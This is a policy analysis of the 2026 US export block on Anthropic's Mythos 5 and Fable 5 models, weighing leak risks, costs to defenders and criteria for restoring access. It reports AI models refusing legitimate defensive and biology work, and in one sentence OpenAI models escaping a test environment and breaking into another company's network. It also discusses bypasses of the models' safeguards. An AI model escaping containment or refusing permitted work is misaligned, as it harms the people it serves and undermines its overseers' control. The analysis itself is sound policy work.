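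For a decision about one model, foreign actors' hidden abilities matter more. A Chinese company may have a stronger model in testing, and an intelligence service may have hacking tools it will never publish. Either would make the true lead time shorter than public scores suggest. Officials may know about some of these abilities from intelligence, which would be a good reason for their estimate to differ from an outsider's.

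The calculation also assumes that the restriction doesn't change the follower's pace, which is doubtful if followers learn from American models' answers. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Suppose 4 of a follower's 14 points a year come from those answers. If every American company cut off its access, the follower would gain 10 points a year, and a 7-point gap would last 8.4 months instead of 6. Blocking one model would add much less, because the follower could still copy the others. The reported delays of Chinese models in November don't show how large this effect is.

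Distillation could also explain why followers look closer to leading models on general benchmarks than on exploits, as The Decoder suggests for Kimi K3. Safeguards keep most exploits out of the answers Moonshot could collect, so it would have to develop its model's exploit skills itself. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro's December results suggest that safeguards did not delay Moonshot for long, at least in attacks on simulated networks.

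### Why a few months can matter

Defenders think even a six-month lead can justify considerable disruption, because they are using the time to fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had similar models. AISI also treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

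Suppose defenders know of 10,000 flaws and fix 1,500 a month. If attackers get an equally capable model after four months, 4,000 flaws remain open. If they get it after six months, 1,000 remain. The two extra months cut the number of targets by three quarters, even though AI hardly advances in that time.

Finding a flaw and writing a fix don't protect users until they install the update. Many projects publish a fix in their source code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study it to work out what the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 did this with the Firefox browser, building working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to account for the time users take to install an update, which can be long for hospital equipment or factory software.

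*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerabilities in the autumn of 2026 that people called "Black October". The teams that respond to attacks were under strain, which Lambert takes as a sign that the system was working. He expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. If that is right, extra months would still have been useful to defenders that autumn.

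This is a strong argument for keeping the most capable hacking models away from attackers for a while, but a weaker one for the June block. The Firefox exploits came from a model that anyone could download, so restricting Fable 5 would not have prevented them. Defenders also need access to benefit from a lead, and the shutdown took Mythos 5 away from them for at least two weeks. Some may have kept working with Mythos Preview or another company's model, but they lost their best tool while their lead over attackers was shrinking.

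## Deciding whether and how far to restrict access

A long lead time makes a restriction worth considering, but the decision also depends on how likely the ability is to leak in the meantime, how much harm would follow, and what everyone else would lose without access. The formula below illustrates how to combine these factors, and all its figures are invented.

### Combining the routes

For each route, p is the chance that a hostile actor gets the ability that way within the lead time. If the routes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failing, so

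**chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)**

Suppose p is 5% for theft of the weights, 30% for distillation and 40% for hostile use, including use through a bypass. The chance of a leak is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.60, or 60%.

A restriction that closes a share e of a route lowers the chance of a leak through that route from p to p(1 − e). A shutdown that closes 90% of distillation and hostile use lowers their chances from 30% and 40% to 3% and 4%, which leaves a 12% overall chance of a leak. The shutdown doesn't close either route completely because someone may already have collected answers or exploits. Screening that closes 40% of distillation and 50% of hostile use lowers their chances to 18% and 20%, which leaves a 38% overall chance.

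Neither measure affects theft. If the chance of theft were 30% instead of 5%, a shutdown would still leave a 35% chance of a leak. So an official who knows nothing about how secure the weights are can't tell how much a shutdown would achieve.

The value of a restriction is

**benefit = fall in the chance of a leak × harm per month × lead time in months**

Harm per month means the extra harm a hostile actor could do each month with this model rather than the best alternative. Suppose it is $100 million and the lead time is six months. Suppose also that a shutdown would cost users $60 million a month in lost use, and screening would cost them $5 million.

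| Over six months | Screening | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of a leak | 22 points | 49 points |
| Benefit | $135 million | $291 million |
| Cost of lost use | $30 million | $360 million |
| Benefit minus cost | $105 million | −$69 million |

The shutdown prevents more than twice as much harm as screening but is still the worse choice. If the harm were $150 million a month, the shutdown would be $77 million better than doing nothing, so an official who compared only those two options would approve it. But screening would be $172 million better than doing nothing. The shutdown is better than screening only if the harm exceeds about $210 million a month.

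The formula overstates these benefits because it treats every leak as if it happened on the first day. If leaks are spread evenly over the six months, the benefits fall by about half.

### When the routes are connected

The three routes, theft, distillation and ordinary use, are unlikely to be independent, since one intelligence service might try them all. The chance of a leak lies between the largest of their three probabilities and the sum. It equals the largest if anyone who could succeed by theft or distillation could also succeed by ordinary use, and the sum if no two routes ever succeed together.

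| Chance of a leak | No restriction | Screening | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes overlap completely | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Routes are independent | 60% | 38% | 12% |
| Routes never succeed together | 75% | 43% | 12% |

The shutdown lowers the chance of a leak by 35 to 63 percentage points, and screening lowers it by 20 to 32. The shutdown prevents more leaks in every row, but its benefit varies almost twofold, so an assessor should report the range.

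Attackers also adapt. If a shutdown led an intelligence service to put more effort into theft, and this raised the chance of theft from 5% to 15%, the total chance would be 21% instead of 12%. Screening is similarly weak because one convincing false identity can be used for both distillation and hostile purposes.

### When nobody knows the harm

Harm per month is the hardest figure to estimate, so an assessor can instead calculate how large it would have to be to justify a restriction. In the example, screening is worthwhile if the harm exceeds about $22 million a month, so officials who disagree about whether it is $50 million or $200 million can still agree on screening.

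Rare disasters are harder to weigh. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the harm would be $20 million a month and a 10% chance that it would be $3 billion. The average is $318 million, which favors a shutdown. If the chance of the severe case is 5%, the average is $169 million, which favors screening. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 5% from 10%. An official who orders a shutdown on these grounds should say that the decision depends on a judgment about how likely the severe case is, and explain that judgment.

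### Five ways to restrict access

The table applies the same formula to five options, again with invented shares. The chance of a leak is 60% without any restriction and 38% with screening.

| Option | Distillation closed | Hostile use closed | Chance of a leak | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one customer | 0% | 2% | 60% | That customer |
| Bar named countries | 10% | 15% | 54% | Users in those countries |
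| License all foreign persons | 50% | 60% | 32% | Foreign users and staff, if the provider can identify them |
| Approve named organizations | 85% | 85% | 15% | Everyone not on the list |
| Shut down | 90% | 90% | 12% | Everyone |

Removing one customer works when the provider has few customers and the concern is about one of them. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials held off on the export controls they had been considering after Anthropic revoked the South Korean carrier's access to Mythos. But removing a customer doesn't fix a bypass that any other customer could use.

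Barring named countries is easy but would have added little protection in June. Anthropic already refused to sell to China, and the people Lutnick feared could hide their location or work through a front company.

Requiring licenses for all foreign persons should, in theory, preserve Americans' access, but in June it was "tantamount to a blanket ban", as the Council on Foreign Relations put it. The 32% in the table applies only to a provider that can tell which of its users are foreign persons. For any other provider, this option costs as much as a shutdown, and officials should use that cost when comparing it with the other options.

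Approving named organizations carries a slightly higher chance of a leak than a shutdown, 15% against 12%, but lets selected defenders keep working. It shuts out everyone officials haven't considered, such as a small security firm or a foreign hospital. Even approved organizations can't fully rely on their access, because Lutnick reserved the right in the June 26 letter to change the list "at any time", Axios reports.

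Commerce could have used this option on the night of June 12 to exempt at least the American organizations among the 111 that the administration had already approved for Mythos. Mythos had fewer cyber safeguards than Fable 5, so bypassing Fable 5's safeguards would have given the approved organizations little.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. If so, suspending even approved customers could have made sense until Anthropic found the group's account. But the report had a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

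Officials can also choose a different option for each model, or leave access open and require better safeguards. Reddie favors combining technical safeguards, monitoring, user vetting and government oversight, which would make misuse harder without trying to eliminate it. This approach is close to the screening in the example, and it suits a public model like Fable 5 better than a list does because most of the model's users want nothing dangerous.

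### What the June block cost

Cyber defenders made the most specific complaints. By June 16, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter organized by Alex Stamos, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Some were more worried about what developers would do next than about losing the tool. Stamos told Axios that the administration had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". If developers remove their models' ability to find flaws to avoid a similar order, defenders will lose it for much longer than 18 days.

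Nobody has published a count of the flaws that stayed open because of the block. If, hypothetically, defenders fix 1,500 flaws a month with Mythos 5 and 1,200 without it, a two-week block would leave about 140 more flaws open. The harm depends on which flaws those are, since attackers may never target most of them but might target one in a hospital network.

Stricter safeguards also hinder defenders. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. According to the U.S. Senate (2026) letter of August 3, signed by five senators, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work. The June order did not cause this, but the incident shows that screening can do more harm than the invented cost of $5 million a month suggests.

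The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that in early June the EU negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Canada's government also gained access to Mythos that month. The block put both allies' access in doubt within days.

Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions. Chandler (2026) reported on June 22, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*, that the administration seemed unlikely to grant the British request. The administration had discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with EU officials but made no commitment. The German Marshall Fund still found that trust between American and European cyber specialists remained strong, which it credits to years of joint operations. The restriction may therefore have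 harmed political relations more than everyday cooperation.

The order probably did only modest direct harm to ordinary customers. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it, and they could return to earlier models. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. A pilot is much easier to interrupt than a system that doctors use every day. The same order a year after release could have done far more harm, so officials who expect to restrict a model have good reason to do it early.

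Some of the costs continued after the block. Bracy quotes a lawyer advising companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable, which may mean paying for and testing a second supplier. Investors also had to consider a new risk. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the low end of Anthropic's valuation 90 days ahead at about $627 billion during the block and about $720 billion after it ended, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures come from one financial model and don't measure actual losses.

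OpenAI's customers were affected too. The senators write that OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 on June 26, after discussions with the administration. Axios reported that OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable.

### Whether governments turned elsewhere

Many foreign politicians said the block proved their countries needed AI of their own. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared reliance on a few models to the risks behind the 2008 financial crisis (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, said the block had made the feared American "kill switch" a reality, but thought it unlikely that ordinary services, such as office software, would be cut off on a large scale or for long.

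But most of the concrete steps came before the block. The table draws on Chandler, the German Marshall Fund, Fortune (2026), Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026), and Stan's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| February | Canada and Germany launch a technology alliance |
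| April | Canada's Cohere agrees to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha; Britain announces a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit |
| June 3 | The European Commission proposes measures on chips, cloud computing and AI, with a target of €422 billion in investment over ten years |
| Early June | Britain announces a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware |
| **June 12** | **The block begins** |
| Mid-June | Indian commentators and politicians debate a proposed $5 billion annual fund |
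| July | The European Commission publishes a plan on cybersecurity and AI |

The Commission's July plan followed the block, but it is partly meant to secure access to advanced models, which Europe still gets mainly from American companies. The June 3 package also leaves most of the market open to American companies. Nolan reports that only around 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and that the Commission has not confirmed how it would finance the investment. The head of a British cloud company told Chandler that 90% of the British government's cloud spending goes to large American providers.

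Rival suppliers reported more interest. Cohere said a large number of governments had contacted it, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees "huge" inbound after the US blocks Anthropic's latest models*, but Cohere benefits from saying so, and those inquiries may not lead to contracts. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American company Palantir with a French supplier. However, Palantir sells data analysis software rather than frontier AI models, and the German Marshall Fund does not report that the block prompted the change.

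Chinese models had also been gaining customers for months. Park, in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%*, cites CNBC figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Chinese models had held at least 30% of enterprise use there every week since February 8, and their share later peaked at 46%. It had averaged 11% over the previous 12 months. Park attributes the rise to prices 60% to 90% below those of American competitors. The block may have added to the rise, but to show that, an analyst would have to compare the weeks before and after June 12 with the existing trend and account for new models and price cuts.

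The senators also point to the stock price of a Chinese AI lab on a US trade blacklist, which roughly doubled after the block. That increase reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show what customers did.

The block gave supporters of domestic AI a strong argument, but there is little evidence so far that it changed what governments bought. Better evidence would be budgets and contracts that went beyond plans announced by early June. An official can't reliably estimate this effect but shouldn't treat it as zero, because a second block would make the first look less like an exception.

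### The criteria that lawmakers asked for

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions and asked for answers by June 26 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Several of the questions match parts of the calculation above.

| Part of the decision | What the members asked | Public response |
|---|---|---|
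| Chance of a leak | What facts and technical tests supported the finding of a military intelligence risk, and who prepared the tests? | Commerce says it evaluated the risk but has published no results |
| Lead time | Do other public models, including open-weight ones, have the same ability, and did Commerce test them all by one standard? | None |
| Milder options | Did officials first ask Anthropic to pause, restrict or repair the model, and how long did it have? | Anonymous officials say they pleaded for hours; Anthropic disputes their account |
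| Equal treatment | Will other developers get similar letters? | BIS says it has tools to use against companies that do not follow the executive order on AI |

Commerce does not appear to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is the July House testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. S&P Global reports that Kessler said other agencies had not reviewed the block and did not need to, because "is informed" letters follow a different process from license applications. That explanation does not include the standard for imposing the block. According to MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, Kessler also described the restrictions as a step toward industry standards.

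Kessler's remark about tools points to a benefit that the formula leaves out. The June 2 executive order asks developers to let the government examine frontier models before release, but they can refuse. A company that has watched Anthropic lose two models may be more willing to cooperate. But because nobody has told it what would trigger a block, it may also do whatever officials ask, even when the evidence is weak.

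The House members asked about Anthropic's opportunity to fix the problem, but not about what users would lose or whether the weights were secure. In August, seven weeks after the block began, the five senators asked how the administration would avoid disrupting customers and allies, and whether its approach was encouraging people to adopt Chinese models. They were also still asking for the basic criteria for distinguishing between an isolated bypass, a flaw that a developer can repair, and an ability too dangerous to leave available.

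### Acting before the evidence is in

Officials had a serious reason not to wait for better evidence. As Hoefer puts it, "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated", whereas a government can lift a shutdown the next day. Loveless, an export lawyer, calls the government's case persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this view, the cautious course is to stop the possible export and argue about the technical merits later. According to Bracy, a senior official told Politico that the administration had first spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

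The example supports a short version of this argument. The shutdown costs $2 million a day, so a three-day pause costs $6 million. Suppose tests during the pause could show whether the harm would be $20 million a month or $3 billion. Nine times out of ten they would show the smaller figure, and officials could lift the shutdown after losing $6 million instead of $360 million. But this works only if someone runs the tests at once and officials act on the results, because a pause without tests just delays the same decision.

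A shutdown can also do permanent harm. If an attacker breaks into a hospital on the tenth day through a flaw that defenders would have found with the model, restoring it on the eighteenth day doesn't undo the harm. SC Media quotes Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, as saying that defenders should assume their adversaries already have frontier models or nearly equal ones. If that is right, a precautionary shutdown mostly hurts defenders. His assumption is plausible for the flaws in the Amazon report, but less so for the full range of what Mythos 5 could do.

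Hoefer separates two theories of control that lead to different answers here. Under the first, the test is whether a model materially adds to what an adversary could already do. Under the second, a sensitive ability is enough to justify control even if rival models have it too. The formula is based on the first theory, because a lead time of zero makes the benefit zero. The second could justify restricting nearly every frontier model.

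Hoefer warns that agencies may drift toward the second theory because it is easier to apply. Urgency makes this more likely, because officials can confirm in one afternoon that a model wrote an exploit but can't establish in that time that no other model could have. But comparing models on a single reported bypass needn't take long. Anthropic did so during the block, and a government laboratory could have done the same in the first few days.

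Acting first can also discourage the reports that officials depend on. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to enforcement. Amazon's researchers reported a bypass, which led to the worldwide shutdown of a product from a company in which Amazon is a major investor. The next company that finds a bypass in an AI product it has a stake in might therefore tell only the developer.

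The Atlantic Council article proposes that an emergency order require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", sent to Congress within 48 hours, and expire after 30 days unless officials renew it with new evidence. The expiry date would not have shortened the June block, which lasted 18 days. The required finding seems too strict for a precaution, because it would stop officials from acting until harm had begun. A written finding that harm is likely, naming the ability, the route and the tests under way, would suit an emergency better. Under the 48-hour rule, Congress would have had the government's reasons by June 14, four days before the House members wrote to ask for them.

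## Deciding when to restore access

A written finding like the one the Atlantic Council article proposed would also have made the June block easier to lift, because officials could have checked whether the original reason for the block still held. Lutnick lifted it in two letters, sent four days apart, without publishing such a finding.

### The letters of June 26 and June 30

The first letter covered only Mythos 5. Commerce dropped the license requirement for the organizations listed in the letter's Annex A and for both their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Semafor, Lutnick had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners to use the model. He also cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, though Axios notes that he did not elaborate on it.

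The word "safeguards" is puzzling here, because Mythos 5 has fewer technical safeguards than Fable 5, which stayed blocked. Lutnick may have meant the list itself.

The second letter withdrew the requirement for both models and all recipients. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. He also listed Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity.

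From June 30, Anthropic did not need a license to offer Mythos 5 to a customer in Lisbon or Seoul. But it still coordinated with the government before adding foreign partners, so a foreign hospital waiting for access had no published rule to consult or decision to appeal.

### What had changed on each route

The table compares what Anthropic and Commerce announced by June 30 with what they left open.

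| Route | Announced change | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Use by foreign users | None; Fable 5 returned worldwide | Why foreign users needed a license on June 12 and not on June 30 |
| Theft of weights | None | Whether Commerce ever examined the security of the weights |
| Copying from answers | None | How much anyone copied from Fable 5 in its first three days |
| Bypass of safeguards | A new classifier and round-the-clock monitoring of bypass reports | What result Commerce required before lifting the block |

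Something may have changed without an announcement. A company has good reason not to publish how it protects its weights, and Anthropic may have given Commerce private assurances. Anthropic's stricter checks against distillation came only later, and it had announced its identity checks before the block.

The classifier does not fit Lutnick's stated reason very well, because it treats an intelligence officer and a student alike. It could still address his concern indirectly, because who can use Fable 5 matters much less if nobody can get dangerous help from it. But that argument does not apply to Mythos 5. Lutnick lifted the restrictions on that model in the same letter, although neither side announced any change to it.

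Fox Business wrote that it was not immediately clear what had persuaded officials. The phrase "now presented" could mean that the repair had reduced the risk, or that two weeks of testing had shown that the risk was small from the start. Anthropic's comparison with other models and CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards both support the second reading.

A third possibility is that Commerce had come to trust Anthropic more. Relations were already bad before June. In February, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Lutnick sent the June 12 letter to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but addressed the next two to Tom Brown, the chief compute officer. Spencer Fane takes this as a sign that the two sides negotiated around the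 political friction. In September, when Axios asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei, he answered, "We trust Anthropic", and added, "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

All three probably contributed. Other developers would like to know how much each one mattered, since the first calls for a better classifier, the second for a quick comparison with rival models, and the third for good relations with the Commerce Secretary.

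### When a block stops being worthwhile

The formula for judging a restriction can also indicate when to end it. In this example, which again uses invented figures, a shutdown costs users $60 million a month and initially lowers the chance of a leak by 49 percentage points. A leak would do $150 million of extra harm a month.

| Situation | Fall in the chance of a leak | Extra harm per month after a leak | Harm prevented per month |
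|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 49 points | $150 million | $73 million |
| A repair halves the chance of hostile use | 37 points | $150 million | $56 million |
| A new rival model reduces what a leak would add | 49 points | $100 million | $49 million |
| Tests show that the first estimate of harm was too high | 49 points | $20 million | $10 million |

The shutdown does more good than harm only in the first row. In the second, the model has become safer, so the shutdown prevents less. In the third, nobody has repaired anything, but attackers have a better alternative. An official who waits for a perfect repair would keep the block in place too long in the last three rows.

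The margins in the first two rows are small, and real estimates would be much rougher than these. The official can record on the first day which of these developments would end the block, and assign someone to look for each.

### Measuring the June decision

A reasoned decision to restore access starts with a stated reason for the block, specific enough for someone to show that it no longer holds. Lutnick cited diversion to military intelligence but did not specify the capability at issue or how it would be diverted. Kessler, the head of BIS, added little in July. According to S&P Global, he told the House that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", and would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. A usable reason might have been that foreign users could get Fable 5 to write exploits that no other model available to them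 could write.

Under that version, testers would try the reported technique and variations on it against the repaired model, then give the same tasks to rival models. They should set the pass mark first, because otherwise the two sides will end up negotiating over whether the result is good enough. To be 95% confident that a technique works less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 independent attempts without a success. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000. Anthropic reported that the new classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, but not how many attempts that figure is based on, and Commerce has published no pass mark.

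If the concern was diversion, someone also had to test the customer screening. Testers could set up 20 front companies, apply for access and count how many were approved. Neither side has reported such a test.

The tester should have no stake in the result. CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the block and then had to justify lifting it. A second tester outside Commerce would have helped. The obvious candidate was Britain's AISI, which had already found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but the June order also covered its British staff. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes the general point that restricting foreign access also shuts out foreign safety institutes and weakens the evidence about shared risks.

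Of these requirements, Commerce came closest to meeting the one for staged access, because it approved a list of organizations first and then everyone. But Anthropic was still setting up access for the approved organizations on June 26, so officials can have learned very little from the first stage by June 30. The stages also involved different models, since nobody outside Anthropic is known to have tried the repaired Fable 5 in ordinary work before it went back on sale.

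Even a longer first stage could have missed problems. A fault that affects one customer in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 organizations. Officials also choose trusted partners because those partners are unlikely to attack anyone, so a trial with them tests whether the safeguards interfere with honest work, but not whether they stop a hostile user.

The June decision is weakest on the conditions for blocking access again. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Almost anything could count as a change of circumstances. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. It also notes that the terms apply to only one company, so other developers remain uncertain.

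It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had broken its commitments. Anthropic described them in more detail than Lutnick did:

- **Early access:** government testers get models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release.
- **Information:** Anthropic notifies the government quickly of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and shares its threat reports before publishing them.
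- **Research:** it provides staff and computing power for joint work on AI security.
- **A common standard:** it works with the government and competitors on a voluntary standard for testing and security.

These promises are useful, but none includes a number. If Anthropic took five days to report a serious bypass, Commerce could call that a breach even if Anthropic considered it quick. A 48-hour reporting limit would settle whether it was a breach.

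The first promise is also partly existing practice. Anthropic says it had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The government had reportedly tested and approved Fable 5, yet the model was blocked three days after release.

### What to watch after a model returns

Bypass reports are the most obvious warning sign, but the raw count is misleading. Anthropic opened a new reporting channel when it restored Fable 5, so reports could rise while the safeguards improved. A better measure would count only serious bypasses and record how long each went unfixed.

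Even the number of serious reports varies by chance. Suppose a model gets an average of four a month, arriving independently. There is a 5% chance of eight or more in any given month, and a 47% chance of at least one such month in a year. A rule that restored the block whenever reports doubled would have nearly an even chance of shutting the model down within a year, even if the average rate hadn't changed. A better trigger would be a single bypass that gives attackers a new ability and stays open past a deadline. The first response could be to switch off the affected function, such as all exploit writing, and leave the rest of the model running.

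Counts of suspicious accounts can mislead, because a provider that stops looking will find fewer. The time between an account's first hostile request and its suspension is more informative. If it rises from two hours to two weeks, each hostile user can do more before being suspended, even if there are fewer of them.

A fall in detected extraction volume may likewise mean only that distillers are hiding better. A provider can check by having its staff run a mock distillation campaign through ordinary-looking accounts and measuring how much they collect before the system detects them.

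A smaller gap between a model and other models usually weakens the case for a new block. Once Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, blocking Mythos 5 again over that skill would have protected very little and taken the model away from people defending real networks. A large gap on another ability, such as writing browser exploits, could still justify a restriction.

Officials should also check whether the repair makes the model less useful to ordinary users. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. If such complaints persist, access is less fully restored than the legal position suggests.

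### The June 2 order and its private framework

Some of this checking could happen before a release. Ten days before the block, President Trump signed an order to arrange this, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

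Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Chatham House says the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

The section on frontier models also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Spencer Fane sees a striking tension between this statement and the later block. The two are legally compatible because Lutnick relied on the export statute and another section of the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact. But a developer could complete the voluntary review and still receive an "is informed" letter. The order gives Commerce a consulting role through its standards institute, the parent body of CAISI, and does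 not mention BIS.

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline but decided not to publish it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official says that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Companies that attended the meetings agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the public doesn't know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

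Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy around the White House's AI evaluation framework "baffling" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In September, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There is a fair argument for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to stay just under the threshold. That argument doesn't apply to the procedure, because publishing how long a review takes and how a company can contest the result would not help an attacker.

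### GPT-5.6's limited first release

OpenAI went through an early version of this process on June 26, the day of Lutnick's first restoration letter. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities. At the government's request, it released the three GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. The public release followed 13 days later, on July 9.

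The case is a useful comparison because GPT-5.6 Sol was also strong at hacking. OpenAI reported that it was competitive with Mythos Preview on one exploit benchmark while using about a third as many output tokens. Yet no customer lost a tool they already relied on, and there is no report of a license requirement or a threat of penalties. OpenAI also intended the preview to test whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still work efficiently.

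The delay still had drawbacks. OpenAI said that this kind of process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others, and should not become "the long-term default". It accepted the arrangement as the fastest way to a broad release. OpenAI is an interested party, but 13 days is a long time for a defender whose attackers already have a comparable tool.

OpenAI's agreement was formally voluntary, but it came two weeks after the block on Anthropic's models, so it is hard to know how free the company felt to refuse.

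### The September accord and the December deadlines

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

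The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced these, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
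| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

A company can meet the second deadline just by signing a contract, because the auditor doesn't have to finish by any set date. The minimum standards are internal to each company, so six companies could adopt six different sets. The board meeting is only a goal.

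None of the published commitments requires a test of foreign access. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Those controls address what a model does by itself, a serious problem but not the one Lutnick cited in June. An auditor could meet every term of the accord without asking who a company's customers are, where copies of its weights are stored or how much model output distillers have collected. Amazon and Microsoft, through whose cloud platforms many customers reach Anthropic's models, did not sign the accord.

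The June 2 order comes closer, because officials may consider foreign ties when they choose the trusted partners who get early access. But the review measures cyber ability, and there is no public evidence that it examines a developer's foreign users or the security of its weights. Anthropic's June commitments cover bypasses and misuse, but also include no published test of foreign access.

An audit could fill much of this gap if the companies asked for one. The work would include tracing a sample of accounts to their owners, trying to open accounts under false identities, and checking the list of weight copies against the servers that hold them. BIS could then ask for the results before it sent another letter. Kessler told the House in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".
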